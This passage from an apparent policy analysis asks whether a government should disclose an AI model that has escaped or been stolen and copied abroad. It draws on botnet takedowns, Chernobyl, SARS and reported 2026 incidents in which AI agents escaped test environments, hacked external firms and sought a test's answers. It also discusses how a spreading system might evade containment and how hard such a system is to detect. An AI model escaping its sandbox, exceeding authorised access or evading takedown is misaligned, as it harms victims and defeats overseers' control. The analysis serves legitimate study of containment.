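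The framework also identifies a "self-exfiltration window", a short period when a capable system has escaped but still depends on a few identifiable computers. A home state has its best chance of containing the system alone during this period. Its chance is poorer against a swarm of weaker agents spread across cloud services and household devices, because the swarm is hard to eradicate completely.

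A's case fits awkwardly into the classes. A measure confined to one data centre can't remove copies in three countries, but removing them doesn't require closing a cloud region. Gruetzemacher expects a sharp jump from restricting a single data centre to much broader measures, because an incident that affects several data centres probably involves a widely distributed system. A few dozen copies could be an exception, because local police could unplug each machine with little disruption. The difficulty would come from the number of governments involved.

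Gruetzemacher assumes that an entrenched incident requires either cooperation or violations of sovereignty. Under that assumption, A may still be able to act alone, though perhaps unlawfully, by violating other states' sovereignty. The assumption adds little independent support to Vermeer's conclusion, especially since Gruetzemacher peer-reviewed Vermeer's paper and draws on it for his own framework.

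### If the home state has the largest cloud companies

A state could do a lot quietly through its own companies. This is a strong argument against premise 2, and neither paper considers it. Amazon, Microsoft and Google together hold more than half of the world market for cloud infrastructure, so a thief who rents processors for a large model may well rent them from an American provider. The US government could give the three companies a way to recognise the model and ask them to close the accounts, without telling any foreign official.

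Removals by American companies could be enough if the model runs only on scarce processors and whoever controls it has no reason to expect a search. But many customers run similar models for legitimate reasons, so the companies could miss a copy even on a machine they have access to. Copies beyond the companies' reach would also remain. If 90% of new copies landed within reach and were removed at once, the rest would still double about every week under daily copying, unless ordinary losses exceeded 10% a day. A thief who noticed the closed accounts could move to other providers and reduce the share within reach.

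For the United States, premise 2 is often doubtful when the copies run on rented machines, but much more convincing when they run on hacked servers in a rival state or on household devices in dozens of countries.

The Chinese government has strong powers over networks at home. Its Cybersecurity Law allows the State Council to approve temporary restrictions on network communications in a region during a major security incident, and in 2009 the authorities cut Xinjiang off from most of the internet for about ten months. These powers don't extend abroad, where Chinese cloud companies have data centres but a much smaller market share than American companies. If a Chinese system spread to American-owned clouds, Beijing might need help from Washington or from American companies, which would be uncomfortable because it sees the United States as its main competitor in AI.

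A middle-sized state has the least reach. It can give orders to data centres on its own territory, and it may be lucky enough, as France was with Retadup, to find that the copies depend on a server there. Otherwise premise 2 is true in nearly every case of spread. One private warning to Washington might give such a state more reach than any measure of its own, although containment would then depend on how the Americans used the information.

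In the hypothetical, a home state with American powers might be able to close the accounts in B and C without telling either government. It would still have no lawful way to remove the copies in D, whose government is probably the one it least wants to tell.

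## What foreign help requires the state to tell

Under premises 3 and 4, foreign help would improve containment, but A can get it only by disclosing the event. No government is known to have asked others to help remove a stray AI system. The closest evidence comes from operations against botnets, which are networks of hijacked computers that criminals control remotely. The operations against Conficker, GameOver Zeus and Emotet show what foreign partners can do and how much they need to know first.

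### Three takedowns

Conficker was a worm that began spreading through Windows computers in November 2008. Each infected machine generated a daily list of 250 internet domain names and tried to contact them for instructions. The worm's author could take command of the machines by registering one of those names. The Rendon Group's *Conficker Working Group* (2011), a review for the US Department of Homeland Security, describes how Microsoft, security firms, researchers and the companies that run domains such as .com set out to register the names first. They began organising on a large scale in late January 2009, and by 12 February they held every name the worm would generate over the next ten days.

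Conficker's author responded with a new version that would generate 50,000 domain names a day across 110 domain endings from 1 April, according to Microsoft's *The Story of Conficker, part 3* (2009). SecurityWeek counts 103 country domains among those endings. The working group had less than three weeks to persuade the registries, the organisations that run these domains, to cooperate. ICANN, the non-profit body that coordinates the internet's naming system, passed them a briefing on the threat, the need to act together and what each registry had to do. It also gave each registry its own list of names (Piscitello, *Conficker Summary and Review*, 2010).

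Most registries cooperated, China's more readily than the group had expected, but some would not block names without a court order. Ritchie (2009), of the Canadian registry, recalled that the registries had no established channel for such requests and no way to block names. *Conficker Survey* (Van Roste, 2009) found that 61% of the country registries surveyed had heard about the worm from ICANN and that national authorities were not a source of information. Only 32% had blocked the names, though Conficker had probably not targeted every registry in the survey.

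The blocking worked on 1 April, but a week later the worm's author updated some machines through direct connections between them. About seven million computers were still infected that October, though the working group had kept most of them from receiving commands.

The GameOver Zeus botnet had no central server for the police to seize, because its machines passed commands to one another. Motherboard's *How the FBI Took Down the Botnet Designed to Be ‘Impossible’* reports that the FBI and its partners decided at the end of 2012 to attack the network itself. They launched the operation about 17 months later, on 30 May 2014. The U.S. Department of Justice's *U.S. Leads Multi-National Action Against “Gameover Zeus” Botnet and “Cryptolocker” Ransomware* lists as partners police from eleven other countries, Europol's cybercrime centre and about fifteen companies and other organisations, including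 Microsoft, CrowdStrike and Dell SecureWorks.

These partners received different information depending on their task. The FBI and its closest partners planned the takeover in weekly calls. Internet providers had to know which relay machines the criminals were using so that they could hand control of those machines to the investigators. Other countries' computer emergency response teams received the addresses of infected computers and helped the owners clean them. By July the criminals had lost control of nearly all the active machines, but the number of infected ones had fallen by only 31%, according to *Department of Justice Provides Update on Gameover Zeus and Cryptolocker Disruption*. More than a year after the takeover, about 30,000 of the original 300,000 were still infected.

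Emotet spread through email attachments, and its operators sold access to the infected computers to other criminals. Eurojust's *World's most dangerous malware EMOTET disrupted through global action* (2021) names the Netherlands, Germany, France, Lithuania, Canada, the United States, Britain and Ukraine as the eight states that took part in the operation against it. Their authorities took over Emotet's several hundred servers from the inside and redirected victims' machines to police-controlled servers. DW's *Investigators shut down 'world's most dangerous' malware* (2021) reports that this followed a two-year investigation. The participating authorities needed to know the plan, but response teams elsewhere received only what they needed to notify victims.

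In April 2021 the German police used their control of the servers to make Emotet delete itself from infected machines. By November, criminals were spreading a new version.

These cases support premise 3, since no single country could have carried out any of the three operations. But the larger operations took well over a year to prepare, and A may have only days. The registries could act within weeks because the working group asked them for something simple. A's request might also be fairly simple, since A already knows where some of the copies are and there may be only a few dozen.

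The support for premise 4 is more limited. Partners needed precise technical details and a reason to act, but they didn't always need to know who was responsible. The registries blocked Conficker's domain names even though nobody could tell them who had written it. However, none of these requests came from a government that was hiding its own connection to the malware.

### The steps of a takedown

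A takedown of A's copies would have five steps:

1. Identify the machines. A can do some of this from home. The Conficker group learned the addresses of infected machines when they contacted names that the group had registered. But a copy that contacts nobody may appear only in the records of a network or cloud company in the host state.
2. Obtain legal authority. An American court authorised the substitute servers that took over GameOver Zeus. For a machine in D, only D's authorities can authorise a seizure.
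3. Act at the same moment. Every host state whose police must seize or disconnect a machine has to agree to a common time.
4. Clean up. Somebody has to remove the copies and close the security holes that let them in. This requires the owner's permission or authority under the host state's law.
5. Watch for a return. A can monitor its own networks, but it needs the host states to monitor theirs.

A therefore needs a host state's consent for at least part of every step, unless a company can act within its own rights, for example by closing an account.

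The third step can fail if one helper acts too soon. Microsoft took legal action against GameOver Zeus in 2012, two years before the joint operation. *GameOver ZeuS* (Sandee 2015) reports that this did not harm the botnet but exposed a large amount of intelligence, and that many of the criminals then changed their online identities. If A warned only B and B closed the rented accounts the same afternoon, whoever controls the copies in C and D would know a search had begun. A therefore has to give the host states a time to act as well as a list of machines.

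Watching for a return is less dramatic, and governments may lose interest in it. In 2008 the security firm FireEye blocked another botnet, Srizbi, by registering its domain names, but it could not afford to continue, and the criminals regained control after about two weeks. Some registries that helped against Conficker also withdrew later. Even after a successful takedown, A would be asking other governments for help for months, and they would probably want to know why it still mattered.

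### Legal channels

The traditional way to obtain evidence abroad, or have something seized there, is mutual legal assistance, in which one state formally asks another to use its legal powers. Requests usually pass through justice ministries and courts. In 2014 a Council of Europe committee found that responses typically took six to 24 months. Even if the number of copies doubled only every few weeks, it would multiply many times over while A waited.

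The Budapest Convention, a cybercrime treaty with about 80 parties, has a faster channel. Each party must run a 24-hour contact point to give technical advice, help preserve data and locate suspects. But the contact point may have no power to seize anything itself. A preservation request mainly stops evidence from disappearing while the slower request is on its way, so it could lead a company in C to keep the files that A wants destroyed.

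A preservation request must also name the offence under investigation and briefly summarise the facts. If a thief took the weights, A can do this easily. This is harder if the system copied itself out, because there might be no human suspect and it might be unclear whether anyone committed a crime.

A can avoid some of this by giving information instead of requesting assistance. The convention allows a state to send another state information that might help it start an investigation, and to ask beforehand that the information be kept confidential. Hacking a university's server is presumably a crime in D, so D's police could open their own case as soon as they had the address. This would usually be quicker than working on A's behalf, but A would still have to tell them at least the address.

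Neither China nor Russia is a party to the Budapest Convention, so a state may have no channel to a rival. Both have signed a newer United Nations convention with a similar network of contact points, but that convention takes effect only after 40 states have ratified it.

### Where an AI system differs

Botnet takedowns mostly work by cutting infected machines off from the people who command them. In July 2014, more than two-thirds of the GameOver Zeus infections remained, but those machines could no longer receive the criminals' orders. An AI system that holds its own weights may not need orders, so if a takedown missed two-thirds of A's copies, they could keep working and multiplying. Cutting connections would help against a system like Guan and colleagues' worm, in which weaker machines rely on a model elsewhere, but somebody would still have to remove the copies on the stronger machines.

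The system may also react to the operation, as botnet operators sometimes do. Four days after the Conficker working group announced itself in February 2009, researchers identified a version of the worm that could receive updates without contacting a particular domain. The FBI agent in charge of the GameOver Zeus case said that the botnet's leader noticed the takeover within an hour and fought it for several more hours. Two anonymous participants, who had prepared for a fight, gave a different account to Krebs on Security (2014). One said he was surprised that the criminals didn't fight back.

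An AI agent might notice faster, since it can check its surroundings continuously. At the pace of Palisade's tests, a copy that survived the first raid could move elsewhere before the second. Nobody has publicly tested whether current systems would respond to a takedown this way, but planners could not safely assume they wouldn't. Planners would also have to keep their plans off any network the system can read, including the email of the hacked university in D.

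Another difference helps the defenders. Conficker could run on almost any unpatched Windows computer, but a large model needs expensive processors. Cloud companies know which customers rent these processors, and a government could probably list most of the universities and firms that own them. Investigators in B, C and D would then have a manageable number of places to look. This advantage shrinks for models small enough to run on household devices.

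The size of the weights also makes them easier to find, at least on a small firm's server. A could send the host states a digital fingerprint, a short code calculated from a file's contents, so that they could search for exact matches. But even a slight change to the weights produces a different fingerprint, so investigators would also need to search for other signs, such as heavy processor use that nobody at the university can explain.

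### Asking for help against "a criminal botnet"

A's officials might try to get foreign help without disclosing anything embarrassing. They could send B, C and D a list of addresses, say that the machines at those addresses belong to a criminal botnet, and never mention AI. Governments receive such requests regularly, so this one might attract little attention. The botnet claim might be partly true, if criminals stole the weights and are running the copies.

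Given the false description, the helpers would probably look for a control server and consider the job half done once they had blocked it. They might remove the program that broke in but leave the weights, which look much like the files of any legitimate AI project. They would have no reason to check other machines with powerful processors, or to suspect that the system could notice their work. They might also give the request low priority, so that B acted on Monday and C the following week.

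Ordinary police procedure could make matters worse. Investigators usually copy the disk of a seized computer to preserve the evidence, which in this case would create another complete copy of the model. Analysts also often run malicious software in a test environment to see what it does. If they did this with A's system and left the environment connected to the internet, the system could start spreading again.

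The pretext would fail once a competent investigator looked closely at one of the machines. The investigator would find an enormous file of weights and a processor running at full load, which botnet malware doesn't usually leave behind. If the weights matched no published model, the investigator would want to know who had built the system. Prompting it might produce a name, since many models output their developer's name when asked, though not always the correct one. The pretext is most likely to last if a cloud company closes the accounts and deletes their contents without inspecting them.

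A would then be in a worse position than if it had said nothing. A silent government can claim that it did not know or was still checking the facts. Once A has asked for help with a botnet, it can't claim ignorance, because the request proves that it knew about these particular machines on a particular date. The claim that it was still checking would also be much weaker, because officials who were unsure could have said so. The helpers could also complain that A had let their staff handle an AI system without warning them.

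A would still need these governments to remove the remaining copies, and they would have reason to doubt every address and description it sent. The pretext's one advantage over silence is that it may get some machines switched off, but A could get the same result by sending the addresses without inventing a story.

### Telling in stages

A can tell a host state more in stages, each of which makes further help possible, so it doesn't have to choose between a false story and a full account.

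| What A tells | What the host state can then do |
|---|---|
| Technical signs of infection, such as addresses and file fingerprints | Find the listed machines, block their connections and close accounts |
| That it is an AI system | Search other machines with suitable processors, avoid running the files, destroy saved copies of the weights and coordinate the timing |
| Whose system it is | Work with the developer's engineers, compare the files with the original and stop suspecting others |
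| What it can do | Prepare for its reactions and decide how much disruption is justified |

Sharing only the technical signs would get A roughly the help it could hope for from the pretext. A would be withholding facts without lying about them, and it could say openly that it could not yet explain more. The Conficker registries did useful work with little more than lists of domain names and a reason to block them. But they only had to block names, not remove anything from a computer.

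When A needs foreign help to remove the system, telling investigators that it is an AI makes the largest practical difference. Investigators who don't know this could follow A's list exactly and still keep a working copy as evidence. Premise 4 is therefore convincing for any operation that has to remove every copy, but weaker if A only wants a few accounts closed.

Knowing whose system it is matters less when unplugging a machine than when something goes wrong and investigators need answers that only the developer has. It also matters if D suspects a third country and is considering how to respond.

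A may struggle to stop at the second stage. Few companies can build a very capable model, and if A knows the addresses of all the copies, other governments are likely to ask how it knows. A could pass the warning through an intermediary, such as a security firm or an international network of response teams. This can work, since the country registries mostly heard about Conficker from bodies other than their own governments. But host governments might take an anonymous warning less seriously, and they would have nobody to ask for details.

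The order of the stages is not fixed either. If the system deletes logs or copies itself when it detects an investigation, A should say so when it first reveals that the system is an AI, even if it withholds the developer's name. A can keep the model's other abilities secret for longer. If A withheld all the capabilities together, police in B could enter a building unprepared for how the system might respond.

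A might also limit what a rival learns by telling different states different amounts, perhaps giving B a full account and D only the addresses. But B and C may share their accounts with each other or with D, and a state that discovers it was told the least may feel deceived even if everything it heard was true.

### A host state that refuses or keeps a copy

Disclosure makes a host state's help possible but does not guarantee it. The reason for a refusal may be purely legal, as it was for the registries that wanted a court order, or it may be political. GameOver Zeus's leader, Evgeniy Bogachev, was a Russian citizen, and the Russian police did not take part in the takedown. Sandee found that parts of the botnet had searched computers in Georgia, Turkey and Ukraine for government secrets, and he speculates that this work may have earned Bogachev some protection.

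The investigators got the cooperation they needed for Russia's .ru domain even without the Russian police. One participant told Krebs on Security that .ru was always a challenge, but that people in the domain-name community knew each other. Similarly, the hacked university's network staff might be willing to help A when D's foreign ministry is not. This is less likely if D's government learns that the server holds a valuable foreign AI model, because the government may then handle the matter itself instead of leaving it to the university.

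If D refuses, B and C can still remove their copies and block connections from the known machines in D. This would slow the spread, but a copy in D could connect through another country. D might also agree to help but do it badly, and A couldn't tell from outside unless the copies showed up again.

D could also clean every machine but keep a copy of the model. Botnet software is rarely worth much to a government, but the weights of an advanced model might be very valuable. D's investigators would need only one disk, and A could not verify that they had destroyed it. Withholding the model's name or abilities would not prevent this, because D learns which computers to search even from the lowest level of disclosure.

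The danger is small if the weights were already public or if D's own intelligence service stole them. A has the most to lose if the model is secret and D has not noticed it. A would then have to choose between leaving a working copy on a rival's university server, where D might find it anyway, and telling D where to look.

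## How likely a hidden event is to come out

Even if A tells D nothing, investigators in D may find the copy on the university's server. Premise 5, that hiding the event may fail, depends on two steps. First, somebody outside A's control must notice the copies or the damage they do (detection). Then that person, or someone who sees the same evidence, must work out whose system it is (attribution). A university that finds a strange program on its server has detected the event, but it may wrongly blame a criminal gang for years.

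The chance of exposure is the chance of detection multiplied by the chance of attribution once somebody has detected the event. If the university has a one-in-four chance of noticing the copy and then a one-in-five chance of tracing it to A, it has a 5% chance of exposing A.

### Chernobyl and disease outbreaks

At 1:23 a.m. on 26 April 1986, a reactor at the Chernobyl nuclear power station in Soviet Ukraine exploded during a safety test. The authorities evacuated the nearby town of Pripyat the next afternoon but told neither the wider Soviet public nor other governments. The wind carried radioactive material towards Scandinavia. Finnish instruments detected a rise in radiation on the evening of 27 April, but nobody raised an international alarm.

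On the morning of 28 April, a worker at Forsmark, a Swedish nuclear power station about 1,100 kilometres from Chernobyl, set off a radiation alarm although he had not been near the reactor. Managers suspected a leak at the plant and sent hundreds of staff away. Then other places in Sweden reported high readings, which pointed to a source elsewhere. The mixture of radioactive substances suggested a damaged reactor rather than a bomb test, and the wind had come from the Soviet Union. Less than a day after the alarm, the Swedes were fairly confident that the source was a Soviet reactor.

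That afternoon, Swedish diplomats in Moscow asked whether there had been an accident, and Soviet officials said they knew of none. At nine in the evening, nearly 68 hours after the explosion, a Soviet newsreader announced in a few sentences that an accident had damaged a reactor at Chernobyl, that those affected were receiving help and that a government commission was at work. She did not say when the accident had happened or that radiation had reached other countries. Earlier that day, the Soviet leadership had discussed making a statement, so the Swedish questions may have hastened the admission without being its only cause.

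Five months later, governments adopted the Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident. It covers accidents that release, or are likely to release, radioactive material that may cross a border and affect another state's safety. The state responsible must notify the states that may be affected "forthwith", either directly or through the International Atomic Energy Agency. It must give the time, place and nature of the accident, and then supply whatever information would help others limit the consequences. This duty applies even if no one has confirmed harm abroad and the state doesn't yet know the cause.

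The convention has large gaps. The home state judges whether a release could matter to other states, and the convention sets no radiation threshold. The state must notify others "forthwith", but there is no deadline in hours. Accidents with nuclear weapons fall outside the duty, although states may report them voluntarily. Nobody has the power to inspect a state that keeps quiet, and there is no penalty under the convention for doing so. Radiation monitors in neighbouring countries probably discourage concealment more than the convention does.

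Those monitors also make Chernobyl an easy case for premise 5. Fallout sets off instruments that many countries run continuously, and its composition can help identify its source. No country has a comparable network for detecting stray AI models, whose traffic may look like ordinary traffic.

Disease outbreaks may be a closer comparison, because somebody has to notice something odd and report it. Halliday, Daborn and colleagues (2012) write in *Bringing together emerging and endemic zoonoses surveillance* that unofficial reports had prompted most of the World Health Organization's recent outbreak investigations. Governments often had reason to stay silent, since reporting an outbreak can reduce a country's trade and tourism. After SARS, which China at first concealed, the revised International Health Regulations allowed the organisation to act without official notification.

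Unofficial reports can also harm the silent state. Halliday and colleagues warn that rumours lack the detail that responders need and can lead to unwarranted sanctions. If a rumour about A's system reached D first, D might hear that A had launched a cyberattack.

### The intrusion at Hugging Face

The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face is a well-documented case of a victim finding an AI system's intrusion before the developer did. OpenAI was running agents on ExploitGym, a test of how well they exploit software flaws, in an environment with no direct internet access. The agents got out through Artifactory, a service that supplied the test machines with software packages, and went looking for the test's answers. According to OpenAI's technical report, they began running code on Hugging Face's systems on 11 July. In under 13 hours they went from a single foothold to administrator-level access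 across several groups of machines.

Hugging Face's monitoring, which uses language models to sort through security alerts, flagged the break-in. The company described it on 16 July in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026). Its staff had reconstructed the attack from more than 17,000 logged events, concluded that an autonomous agent had carried it out, and reported it to law enforcement. They did not know which model the agent used or who had launched it.

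OpenAI didn't know either, and on 17 July it contacted Hugging Face as a worried customer to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, dates this first contact to 16 July, based on a conference talk by OpenAI. On 19 July an alert led OpenAI's staff to agents that had broken into parts of the company's network, but nobody yet saw a connection with Hugging Face.

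The connection came on 20 July, after OpenAI's investigators found Hugging Face login credentials among files that the agents had stored in a third party's account and contacted Hugging Face to have them cancelled. Hugging Face had already cancelled two of them while dealing with its own intruder, and had found the name of an OpenAI server in its evidence. OpenAI (2026) announced the next day that its models were responsible, five days after Hugging Face's disclosure (The Record, *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*).

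The attack was therefore detected several days before it was attributed, which happened when two companies shared what they knew. Hugging Face might have been able to trace the attack from the server name without OpenAI's help, but such a clue is much easier to recognise once the server's owner has been in touch.

The case is weaker evidence about states. OpenAI was not hiding the intrusion, because it did not know that its agents were responsible. Hugging Face is an AI company with unusually good tools, which the small firms in D would not have. NPR's *OpenAI blamed a hacking event on its AI models gone rogue* describes Hugging Face as New York-based, so the developer and the victim were in the same country and could resolve the matter between themselves. In *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face*, the security specialist Bruce Schneier (2026) thinks the attack would have caused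 an international crisis if the model had belonged to a Chinese company. A victim in D would probably take its evidence to its own government before contacting a company in A, and this could delay the attribution or lead to a wrong one.

### Who else could expose the event

A security firm may do better than any single victim. It works for many customers, so it can match an attack on a company in D with one on a company in B.

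Cloud companies know who rents their processors and how heavily each customer uses them. *Signals in the Noise* (Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues, 2026) draws on interviews with 14 specialists about how outsiders might detect an AI system beyond human control. It rates the feasibility of spotting a system that replicates across infrastructure as low from public information but high with a regulator's access to company data. The most reliable signal it identifies is network traffic to the few cloud providers that run advanced models for other people. A's copies would not produce this signal, since they carry their own weights. The paper adds that systems running entirely on local machines leave fewer external traces. The rented copies in B and C are therefore probably easier to expose than the hacked ones in D, unless the university's staff notice something.

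A foreign intelligence service might detect the event and attribute it at the same time, for instance by reading messages between A's officials. According to Dutch press reports from 2018, the Netherlands' intelligence service got inside a Russian hacking group's network in 2014, watched the group attack American targets and warned the United States. A service may keep such a discovery quiet to protect its source. In that case, A could still believe its secret was safe when D already knew about the event.

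A state body can also publicly report what a foreign model has done. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the UK's AI Security Institute reported in August that Claude Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the live internet. This happened in one of the institute's own tests, so it knew which model was responsible.

People in A who work on the incident already know whose system it is, so a leak from any one of them could reveal this to outsiders. Their number grows quickly. OpenAI's response to the Hugging Face intrusion involved teams from across the company, outside lawyers, the security firm CrowdStrike and two research groups, METR and Redwood Research. If 200 people know A's secret and each has a 1-in-500 chance of leaking it within a year, the chance of at least one leak in that year is about 33%.

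**The press.** In May 2026 Google's Gemini model broke into three companies during a test by Irregular, a firm that evaluates models' hacking abilities. The Tribune's *Google’s Gemini breaks out of test environment to hack three external firms* explains that the simulated target shared its name with a real business and the test environment was connected to the internet by mistake. In one run Gemini guessed passwords until it got in. In two others it used login details it found in public code repositories. The Straits Times' *Gemini hacked 3 companies in first known breakout by Google’s AI* (2026) calls this the first known case of Google's AI systems hacking other companies autonomously.

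Irregular told Google about the intrusions in late July, after the news about Hugging Face. Google informed the three companies and the federal authorities, but did not confirm the intrusions publicly until September, after The Wall Street Journal asked about them. Google argued that it did not need to announce them because Gemini had done no damage and had stopped once it recognised that the systems were real. *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* (Sabin, 2026) reports that Google was by then one of the only AI labs that had not disclosed a security lapse.

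Google said nothing publicly for about seven weeks after it found out. Its secret was much smaller than A's would be, because the victims and the American government already knew. But telling them also meant that more people could talk to a reporter, and A would run the same risk if it warned B privately.

A parliament is unlikely to find a stray copy, but it can make people answer questions in public. Information Age, an Australian technology publication, reports that OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, travelled from the United States to face a parliamentary committee that wanted to know about OpenAI agents that had accessed data in at least five Australian government websites. A committee in B could ask A's developer when it first told A's government about the event, and a developer with many customers in B might find it hard to refuse to answer.

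**The developer.** OpenAI identified itself one day after it made the connection with Hugging Face. Inquirer's *AI models’ breakout from human control sparks ‘told-you-so’ moment* reports that the company briefed the White House that week. OpenAI has since told more than 100 organisations worldwide about incidents involving its agents. One, an Australian government agency, learned of a breach from the company's email.

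So A's officials might still be discussing whether to warn C when the developer's lawyers write to the cloud company there. A's government could order the developer to keep quiet, if its laws allow that, but it would have to hide the order as well. The developer might also decide that it has more to fear from lawsuits abroad than from its own government.

### How the chances add up

Suppose each of *k* foreign parties, such as victims, cloud companies and security firms, has a chance *p* of both detecting the event and attributing it to A. A keeps its secret only if all of them fail, so if their chances are independent, the chance of exposure is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*.

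| Foreign parties | Exposure if *p* is 1% | If *p* is 5% | If *p* is 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 5% | 20% |
| 5 | 5% | 23% | 67% |
| 20 | 18% | 64% | 99% |
| 50 | 39% | 92% | over 99% |

These values of *p* are invented, and they mean little without a time period, because a copy that nobody notices in its first month may be noticed in its second. If the chance is 5% per month and each of A's three host states has one such party, the chance of exposure is 14% in the first month and 84% over a year.

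In reality the parties' chances are not independent, partly because many of them use the same security products, so a system that can hide from one party can often hide from the others. Suppose there is a 50% chance that nobody can find the system, and a 50% chance that each party has a 10% chance of finding it. The average chance per party is still 5%, but with fifty parties the chance of exposure falls from 92% to 50%, and adding more parties could never raise it above 50%.

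Sharing evidence has the opposite effect. The formula requires a single party to complete both steps, whereas Hugging Face and OpenAI each held part of the answer. Suppose twenty parties each have the university's odds, a 25% chance of detecting the event and a 20% chance of being able to trace it. If they pool their evidence, the chance that at least one detects the event and at least one can trace it is about 99%. If they work alone, the chance that at least one can do both is 64%. This calculation is optimistic, since all the parties may lack the same crucial clue.

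Before anyone has noticed anything, the shared blind spots probably matter more, so the simple formula overstates the risk to A. Once one party has found a copy and started asking others about it, the formula is more likely to understate the risk.

News of one incident can also prompt searches for others. After OpenAI's admission, Anthropic went through its own test records, and Irregular alerted Google. If an unrelated AI incident made headlines, cloud companies in B and C might start looking for stray models. A's risk of exposure would then jump even though its own system hadn't changed.

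As a system spreads, a government usually needs more help, and the event is more likely to be exposed. A government therefore can't count on secrecy in the large events where it most needs foreign help. The risk of exposure rises fastest at the beginning. If each party that could find the system has an independent 5% chance of exposing it, going from one party to twenty adds 59 percentage points to the risk, and going from twenty to fifty adds only 28. By the time fifty parties could find the system, the chance of exposure is about 92%, so a government that has stayed silent until then has little chance of keeping the event secret.

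A's need for help from other states doesn't always rise with the chance that the event will come out. If a thief quietly runs two copies inside a government building in D, A needs D's help, but anyone outside D is very unlikely to notice. A weak system on household devices could be in dozens of countries, but the owner of an infected smart oven is unlikely to detect anything. For such a system, it makes more sense to count the internet providers and security firms that might notice the traffic than to count the owners.

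### Secrets that lasted

Successful concealments are missing from the public record, so cases like Chernobyl, Hugging Face and Google can't show how often hiding fails.

Some secrets last long enough to serve their purpose. In September 1957 a tank of radioactive waste exploded at the Mayak nuclear complex in the Urals, and the Soviet authorities evacuated more than 10,000 people. The disaster became widely known in the West in 1976, when the exiled Soviet biologist Zhores Medvedev wrote about it. American intelligence had picked up reports many years earlier but kept them secret. The Soviet government acknowledged the disaster only in 1989. Most of the fallout had landed inside the Soviet Union, which made the disaster much easier to hide than Chernobyl.

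A state does not always admit to an accident, even when the radioactive cloud crosses borders. In the autumn of 2017, monitoring stations across Europe detected radioactive ruthenium-106 at levels too low to be dangerous. Scientists traced the cloud to the southern Urals and identified Mayak as the most likely source, but Russia denied that the release came from there.

Developers' searches of their own records are a better guide to how often victims notice an AI system's intrusions, because these searches can find cases that no victim has reported. On 27 July 2026, Anthropic notified the organisations affected by the three incidents it found in its July search. PBS's *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 organizations during testing* dates the earliest intrusions to April. Two of the three victims said they had not detected the intrusions. In the Australian hearing, Kwon agreed that the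 breach of a data portal belonging to Medicare, the public health insurer, "might not have been discovered" without OpenAI's email.

These few cases suggest that organisations often miss a brief intrusion. But they appear to be cases of reach, whereas A's copies would still be using processors and electricity in B, C and D months later. Somebody would have a new chance to notice them every day. Nobody has data on how long such copies would go unnoticed.

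## What it costs to be found to have hidden it

A loses nothing by keeping a secret that is never discovered. But suppose investigators in D trace the copy on the university's server to A and learn that A's government had known about it for three months. Under premise 6, A then loses more than it would have lost by telling.

This extra loss is the concealment penalty. It excludes what A loses because the event becomes known, and the damage from going without foreign help, which belongs to the containment route. Suppose, in invented units, that A loses 10 because the event becomes known, 4 because the copies had three extra months to spread, and 6 because other governments resent the silence. The concealment penalty is 6.

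If A is found to have hidden the accident, other governments may believe A less afterwards, mistake the accident for an attack, hold A legally responsible for failing to warn them, or give A less help next time.

### Whether reputations form

Officials in C cannot observe whether A is the kind of state that warns others of danger, so they have to infer it from what A does. If they learn that A kept quiet for three months, they may conclude that A puts its own secrecy ahead of C's safety, and wonder what else it has not mentioned. They may also want proof the next time A assures them that a model is safe.

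Political scientists disagree about whether governments reason this way. Jonathan Mercer, in *Reputation and International Politics* (1996), studied crises between the European great powers before the First World War. He started from a finding in social psychology that people tend to blame unwelcome behaviour on character and attribute welcome behaviour to circumstances. Only explanations based on character create a reputation, because circumstances change. When a rival backed down, its opponents were pleased, attributed this to the pressure it was under, and did not assume that it would back down again. Mercer concluded that states should not fight wars to protect a reputation for resolve.

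Daryl Press reached a similar conclusion in *Calculating Credibility* (2005), using records of how leaders judged their opponents' threats in the crises before the Second World War and over Berlin and Cuba. The leaders paid much more attention to an opponent's present power and interests than to whether it had kept its word. The Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev repeatedly set deadlines over Berlin and let them pass, yet American and British officials took his later threats no less seriously.

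Michael Tomz examined three centuries of government borrowing in *Reputation and International Cooperation* (2007). Lenders charged unfamiliar governments higher interest rates, lowered those rates as the governments repaid, and treated those that defaulted as worse risks. They also considered the circumstances, so a default during a worldwide depression harmed a government's reputation less than one in good times.

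Alex Weisiger and Keren Yarhi-Milo argued in *Revisiting Reputation* (2015) that a reputation for weakness matters most before a crisis begins, because it tempts other states to start one. In their view, the doubters missed this effect because they looked for it in records of crisis meetings. Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo found in data on military disputes that states that had backed down were more likely to face new challenges later.

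Most of this work is about resolve, meaning whether a state will fight, whereas hiding an accident bears on honesty. In this case, Mercer's theory implies that A's reputation would suffer, because A's silence would be unwelcome to B, C and D alike, and all three would tend to blame it on A's character. Tomz's lenders may be the closest comparison, since they dealt with the same governments repeatedly and could check whether each had kept its promises. If A had waited four days because it had only a rumour to go on, B might excuse the delay much as lenders excused a default in a depression, but a delay of three months would be harder to excuse.

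A bad reputation may also stay within one area. George Downs and Michael Jones argued in 2002 that a state has several reputations, because its partners know it has different reasons for keeping an environmental agreement than for keeping a trade agreement. If so, B would doubt what A told it about AI incidents, and perhaps about cyberattacks, but would still trust A's trade commitments. Even this narrower loss could matter a great deal to a leading AI power, since other governments have few ways of checking what it tells them about its models.

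### SARS

China's handling of severe acute respiratory syndrome (SARS) is a well-documented case of a government hiding a danger that crossed borders. The first known case was in Foshan, in the southern province of Guangdong, on 16 November 2002. Sources differ on when Beijing found out. Malani and Laxminarayan (2007), in *Incentives for surveillance and reporting of infectious disease outbreaks*, write that Guangdong's health authorities reported a cluster of unusual pneumonia cases to the national health ministry in November 2002. According to the chronology in *China's Engagement with Global Health Diplomacy*, the provincial government did not inform the central government until 8 February 2003.

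Secrecy slowed the news even within the government. *Trust, risk, and the challenge of information sharing during a health emergency* (Lencucha and Bandara, 2021) cites research by the political scientist Yanzhong Huang on a report marked "top secret", which went unopened for about three days because nobody authorized to open it was available. Honest error also caused some of the delay. According to *Pains and Gains from China's Experiences with Emerging Epidemics*, autopsies of several early patients revealed chlamydia, a bacterial infection, and a medical examiner wrongly blamed the disease on it.

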